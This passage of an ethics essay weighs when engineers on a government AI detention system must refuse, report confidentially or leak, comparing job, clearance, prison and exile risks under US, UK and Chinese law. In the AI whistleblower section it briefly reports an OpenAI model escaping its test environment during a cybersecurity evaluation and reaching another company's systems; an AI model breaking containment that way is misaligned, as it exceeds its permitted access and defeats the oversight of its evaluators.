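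Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, gave several reasons why staff now have less influence. Layoffs have made workers easier to ignore, and managers think AI may replace some engineers. After Maven, Google also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. The DeepMind researcher added that some colleagues had never heard of the letter, or even of the deal. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms.

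This loss of influence weakens the duty to protest more than the duty to refuse. A letter is worth signing partly because it might change the company's decision, which is now less likely. But an engineer who refuses still withholds their own work, even if nobody listens.

Employers can also suffer for refusing. After Anthropic would not accept the "any lawful purpose" terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Unlike a single resignation, asking a company to refuse therefore means asking it to risk other people's jobs too.

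Since 2017, most US federal employees have had the right to refuse an order that would make them break a law, rule or regulation. But many people in a national AI program work for contractors, and Congress has been considering a similar right for them. The Senate's text of the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act (congress.wiki, 2026) would protect defence contractors' staff who refuse an order that would break a law related to a contract or grant. According to Congress Docket, a 2025 predecessor would also have protected members of the intelligence community.

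The House debated the contractor bill on 30 November 2026. Glenn Grothman, the Republican who had moved the bill, told the House that an inspector general had found that missing protections discouraged contractors from coming forward. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that the ayes won a voice vote, but Grothman then objected that too few members were present, which postponed the decision.

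Even if the bill becomes law, it will protect only people who refuse unlawful orders. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. An engineer could be right to refuse to build such a system and still lose her job.

### Speaking out without revealing secrets

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned) because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter complaining that confidentiality agreements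 kept them from voicing their concerns.

Kokotajlo already owned the equity, so it counts as a possible loss, and he had to risk it without knowing that OpenAI would back down. Someone with a mortgage and no savings might have found that much harder.

Other employees may never be able to prove retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said her objections had nothing to do with it and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Without taking a side, Sayidali and colleagues argue that outsiders can hardly ever tell who is right, and that this uncertainty is itself a warning to everyone still working there.

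No US federal law yet protects AI company staff specifically. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and it was referred to a Senate committee the same day, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). More than a year later, Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed that referral as the latest step. In his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the senator says restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements deter current and former staff from going to the government or Congress.

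The bill would protect someone who discloses a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal employees have been protected under that standard for decades, whereas private-sector laws mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body.

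In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but covered contractors as well. The House passed its version of the bill in July by 216 votes to 212. According to the watchdog group POGO (2026), the Senate's version failed to reach the floor on a vote of 50 to 46, so in September negotiators from the two chambers were preparing to work from the House's bill and a Senate committee's text. Those negotiations were probably the amendment's best route into law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a separate draft from Rep. Obernolte's office (2026), also has a section against retaliation.

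California's SB 53 already protects some safety warnings, but only those about a danger of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It mainly covers employees responsible for handling the most serious safety risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

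The engineer's warning would probably fall outside the California law, because two hundred wrongful detentions, though a grave harm, are not deaths or injuries. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it offers little protection to anyone worried about a lawful national program.

Federal employees could soon risk more by speaking out. In September 2026 the Trump administration was considering a drastic expansion of non-disclosure agreements in federal agencies. Virginia Democrats responded with a bill that would let whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplines them for breaking such an agreement (Wagner, 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*).

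### Revealing classified information

Under the US Espionage Act of 1917, anyone who passes national defence information to a person not entitled to receive it faces up to ten years in prison for each offence. The Act makes no exception for journalists or for leaks in the public interest. Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst who gave a reporter documents about drone strikes, received a sentence of 45 months in 2021. Reality Winner, a contractor's employee who sent a news site one secret report on Russian hacking, received 63 months in 2018.

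Under a 1998 law, staff and contractors of US intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to the congressional intelligence committees after going through an inspector general. Later laws forbid agencies to retaliate, but intelligence staff generally have to pursue a complaint inside the executive branch and cannot sue. Losing a clearance can end a career in work that requires one, even if no one fires the employee for speaking. A clearance is especially hard to win back because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that the board hearing federal employees' appeals may not review the merits of a decision to deny one.

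British penalties are lower, but the defences are no better. The Official Secrets Act 1989 sets a maximum of two years in prison for most unauthorised disclosures. In 2002 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5, could not defend his leaks by arguing that they served the public interest. He was sentenced to six months in prison. Katharine Gun, a translator at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked a 2003 memo about a plan to spy on United Nations delegations. Prosecutors dropped the case against her in 2004.

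Britain's main whistleblowing law excludes the staff of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. It also excludes any disclosure that is itself a crime. An engineer at a private contractor could therefore bring a claim under it if punished for making an internal report, but not if punished for giving classified test results to a newspaper.

The surveys of whistleblowers mentioned earlier do not separate people who reported through lawful channels from people who leaked, so they are little help in estimating the risks for an engineer who writes in confidence to a committee.

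### When people cannot leave

Some governments can also stop a researcher from leaving the country. *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes new Chinese border rules that took effect on 15 September 2026. China can bar citizens who commit crimes overseas that endanger national security from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. It can also bar people from leaving if they break the rules on exporting or importing technology and endanger industrial or technological security. China's internet regulator said the rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers.

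Leading AI staff in China already face tighter controls, even if they have broken no law. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes travel restrictions since early 2026 on top AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that by late September, spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed Beijing's permission for even a short trip abroad. The sources expected the list of people to grow.

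These reports are about travel controls and do not show that anyone has gone to prison for refusing AI work. But if a researcher wants to stop, the state can threaten family members who cannot travel, and a researcher who cannot emigrate has no safe place from which to speak. Under China's criminal law, passing state secrets to people abroad is punishable by five to ten years in prison, and up to life in especially serious cases.

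### Which losses release the engineer

We can compare these losses across the three positions using the system that will wrongly detain two hundred people for a year each. The engineer trained it before she saw the test results. Suppose refusing further work has a one-in-ten chance of stopping the system, since the program will probably find someone else. Refusing then spares innocent people a total of twenty years of detention on average. Reporting to the oversight committee has the same chance and spares them the same amount. A leak to a journalist has a three-in-ten chance and spares them sixty years, but the breach of secrecy counts as a harm equal to forty, which leaves twenty.

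The harm at stake is now equal for all three acts, so any differences between them come from the duties themselves. The earlier ratios still apply. A bystander must give up one year if that spares others ten, and someone who contributed in ignorance must give up one year if that spares others one. The one-to-one ratio also applies to refusing, assuming that officials check each name and the engineer therefore enables the harm.

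The rescue position then sets her limit at twenty years for refusing and two for reporting or leaking. The remedial position sets all three limits at twenty years because she helped to build the system. The strict form of the no-asymmetry position also sets all three at twenty years, but it would apply the same limit to a bystander. The lenient form sets all three at two years.

Each row of the table lists a loss and, in brackets, an invented prison term that the engineer might find equally bad. The cells list the positions on which she no longer has the duty if that loss is certain.

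| Loss | Abstaining | Authorised reporting | Unauthorised disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus or equity (six months at most) | None | None | None |
| Job (one year) | None | None | None |
| Clearance and career (three years) | Lenient | Rescue, lenient | Rescue, lenient; none if secrecy lapses |
| Prosecution and prison (five years) | Lenient | Rescue, lenient | Rescue, lenient; none if secrecy lapses |
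| Exile (eight years) | Lenient | Rescue, lenient | Rescue, lenient |
| Death (a hundred years) | All | All | All |

Losing a bonus for the harmful work doesn't count as a sacrifice, because the engineer has no claim to it. Losing vested equity does count, and treating the loss of a fortune as equivalent to six months in prison may understate it. Someone might prefer two years in prison to losing $2 million, and for that person losing equity belongs in the same row as losing a career.

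If the engineer's duty of secrecy lapses, the last column changes because the limit under the rescue and lenient views rises from two years to six. Losing her career or spending five years in prison then no longer releases her, but eight years of exile still does.

People who reveal secrets may have to live in exile. Edward Snowden went to Russia in 2013, after giving NSA documents to journalists, and became a Russian citizen in 2022. A single engineer who speaks the language of her new country may find exile easier than a year in prison, while someone who leaves young children behind may find it harder than ten years in prison.

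The job row depends most on the size of the harm. Suppose the system would wrongly detain only twenty people for a year. Refusing and reporting would each spare others two years of detention on average. Under the rescue position, the engineer would have to give up to about ten weeks to report but up to two years to refuse. Losing her job would therefore be enough to excuse her from reporting but not from refusing.

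The final row would change if the system chose people for execution, because a strict duty not to kill could then bind the engineer even if following it would lead to her death.

The table treats every loss as certain. If a confidential report has a one-in-twenty chance of ending the engineer's career, the expected loss is about eight weeks, or somewhat more if larger losses count disproportionately. That is far below two years, so the engineer must report under all the positions. Laws like the stalled AI bill matter because they make the loss less likely, without changing the limit.

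### A recruit who can decline

Suppose a recruit is offered a job on the team that will operate the system. At his last interview, after he has signed a secrecy agreement, a manager mentions the error rate. He has been out of work for some time, and declining would mean another few months of searching, which he would find about as bad as two months in prison. Losing the high salary does not count as a burden, because he would earn it by detaining innocent people.

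If his refusal has only a one-in-fifty chance of stopping the system, because a rival will almost certainly take the post, it spares other people four years of detention on average. The most he must bear is four years on the rescue, remedial and strict views, and nearly five months on the lenient view. He would lose less than either limit, so he must decline on all four views. On the lenient view, he could accept the post if declining meant something much worse, such as losing treatment that his child needed.

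The recruit might also write to the oversight committee. He has no documents, so suppose that his letter has a one-in-a-hundred chance of stopping the detentions and would spare others two years on average. Because he has contributed nothing, the remedial view treats him as a bystander. The remedial, rescue and lenient views require him to give up at most about ten weeks, while the strict form requires up to two years. If the committee would keep his name secret and he would give up only a week or two to avoid the remaining risk, he must write on every view. If the committee would tell the agency, and the agency would then bar him from classified work permanently, only the strict form requires him to write.

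He has no duty to talk to a journalist. His unsupported story might have a one-in-fifty chance of stopping the system. That would spare others four years, but the breach of secrecy would outweigh this benefit. Even if secrecy lapsed, a five-year sentence would exceed the four years that the strict form requires.

A recruit can refuse more safely than anyone already in the program. If he accepts, moves his family and lets his other skills lapse, he will lose much more by refusing later, and he will also have helped to do the harm.

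### A senior engineer whose system is in use

A senior engineer finished training an AI system last year. It is now in use, and she has just seen results showing that it will lead to two hundred people being wrongly detained over the coming year. She still has to update it each month. If she could move to a different project in the agency, she would lose almost nothing by refusing to update it, and every view of the duty to refuse would require her to do so.

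Suppose instead that the agency will cancel her clearance if she refuses, and that this would end her career in the field, a loss equivalent to three years in prison. With twenty years of other people's detention at stake, the rescue, remedial and strict views still require her to refuse. The lenient view lets her continue, because it requires her to bear a loss of at most two years.

But refusing is not enough for her, because the system will go on detaining people without her updates. She should first try to get her managers to withdraw or repair it. If they will not, she should report it confidentially to the oversight committee, which offers the same one-in-ten chance. If the report again carries an expected loss of about eight weeks, all the positions require her to make it. She should report before she resigns if leaving would cut off her access to the evidence, and she can stop updating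 the system in the meantime.

Now suppose that the committee hears her and does nothing. Her only remaining option is a leak, with a three-in-ten chance of success. In the United States, a sentence like those of Hale and Winner might run to five years, and the end of her career counts as three more, for a total of eight. Under the rescue and lenient views, she must bear up to two years if secrecy still counts against the leak, and up to six if it no longer does. Eight years exceeds both limits, so neither view requires her to leak.

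On the remedial and strict views her limit is at least twenty years, so she must leak and accept prison. Many people will find that too much to ask of someone who trained the system in good faith. A defender of the remedial view can accept this objection and lower the ratio. If someone who contributed in ignorance owed only three tenths of the harm at stake, her limit would be six years while secrecy counts, and she could stay silent. This argument would not excuse an engineer who had known about the errors from the start.

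The country can matter as much as the theory. In Britain, the same leak would usually carry at most two years in prison, bringing her total loss, including her career, to five years. On the rescue and lenient views, she could still stay silent as long as secrecy counts against the leak. If secrecy lapsed, she would have to leak, because five years is less than six. Lighter penalties can therefore create a stricter duty. This seems odd, but it follows from any view on which losses limit duties, just as a swimmer owes more to a drowning child on a calm day than in a storm.

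### A researcher for whom refusing means prison

In a closed state, a researcher trains a similar system, which will also cause two hundred people to be wrongly detained for a year each. If he refuses, he will go to prison for five years. No independent body will hear a complaint, and his wife and children cannot leave the country without permission.

Whether he must refuse and go to prison can depend on how easily the state could replace him. If few others could do his work, his refusal might have a one-in-ten chance of stopping the system, as the engineer's did. The rescue, remedial and strict views would then require him to refuse, and only the lenient view would let him carry on. If the state could replace him within weeks, the chance might fall to one in fifty. He would then serve five years in prison to spare others an expected four years of detention, and none of the views would require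 him to refuse.

That verdict also depends on treating his work as enabling harm rather than doing it. If the police arrested everyone the system identified, his work would come closer to doing harm. With the ten-to-one ratio used earlier for doing harm, even the one-in-fifty chance would give a limit of forty years. The rescue, remedial and strict views would then again require him to refuse.

The threat of prison excuses a researcher, at most, from acts that would get him imprisoned. He can still avoid volunteering, turn down a promotion by citing his health, and work no faster than he has to. If he can do these things safely, he has no excuse for doing the harmful work eagerly.

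If a researcher were imprisoned for five years for refusing, his family would also lose him for those years. If the state would punish them as well, their loss would be larger, and he may not be entitled to impose it on them. Travel controls on relatives matter morally here because they prevent him from moving his family out of the state's reach before he refuses.

Reporting inside the state would achieve nothing, since the report would go to the ministry that ordered the system. The researcher could pass documents to a foreign journalist instead, and the presumption against leaking hardly applies because an undemocratic state has little claim to keep its wrongs secret. But foreign coverage might have only a one-in-fifty chance of freeing anyone. The most he would have to bear is about five months in prison on the rescue and lenient views, and four years on the remedial and strict views.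 A ten-year sentence exceeds all of these limits, so he may keep silent.

The duty to abstain may bind him most clearly before any of this happens. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that China's controls could make ambitious specialists choose early in their careers between staying at home and leaving. If he can foresee that the state will one day want his skills for detention, and he can still emigrate or choose another field, then under any of the positions he would be expected to make the sacrifice that abstaining requires. A decade later, he may be too valuable for the state to let go.

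### Verdicts that the positions share

The table sets out what each view requires in the three cases. The senior engineer's leak assumes American penalties.

| Person and act | Rescue | Remedial | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit declines the post | Must | Must | Must | Must |
| Recruit writes to the committee in confidence | Must | Must | Must | Must |
| Recruit talks to a journalist | Need not | Need not | Need not | Need not |
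| Senior engineer refuses updates and loses her career | Must | Must | Must | Need not |
| Senior engineer reports to the committee in confidence | Must | Must | Must | Must |
| Senior engineer leaks after the committee fails | Need not | Must | Must | Need not |
| Hard-to-replace researcher refuses and goes to prison | Must | Must | Must | Need not |
| Easily replaced researcher refuses and goes to prison | Need not | Need not | Need not | Need not |
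| Researcher in a closed state leaks abroad | Need not | Need not | Need not | Need not |

The positions agree on six of the nine acts, either because the person would lose very little or because the act would almost certainly fail and have terrible consequences. The recruit and the senior engineer can therefore write to the committee without first deciding whether staying silent is allowing harm or taking part in it.

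The views still differ on cases where the loss is heavy and the act has a fair chance of helping. Only the lenient view allows people to keep working on the system to save their careers or their liberty, and anyone who thinks enabling harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it has reason to reject that view. The dispute over the senior engineer's leak is harder to settle because it depends on how much someone owes for harm she unknowingly contributed to.

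An agency or legislature can remove much of this disagreement by reducing what people stand to lose. If the senior engineer could refuse the updates and keep her clearance, even the lenient view would require her to refuse. If a committee with the power to stop the program protected her name and acted on her evidence, she would not have to choose between silence and a leak.
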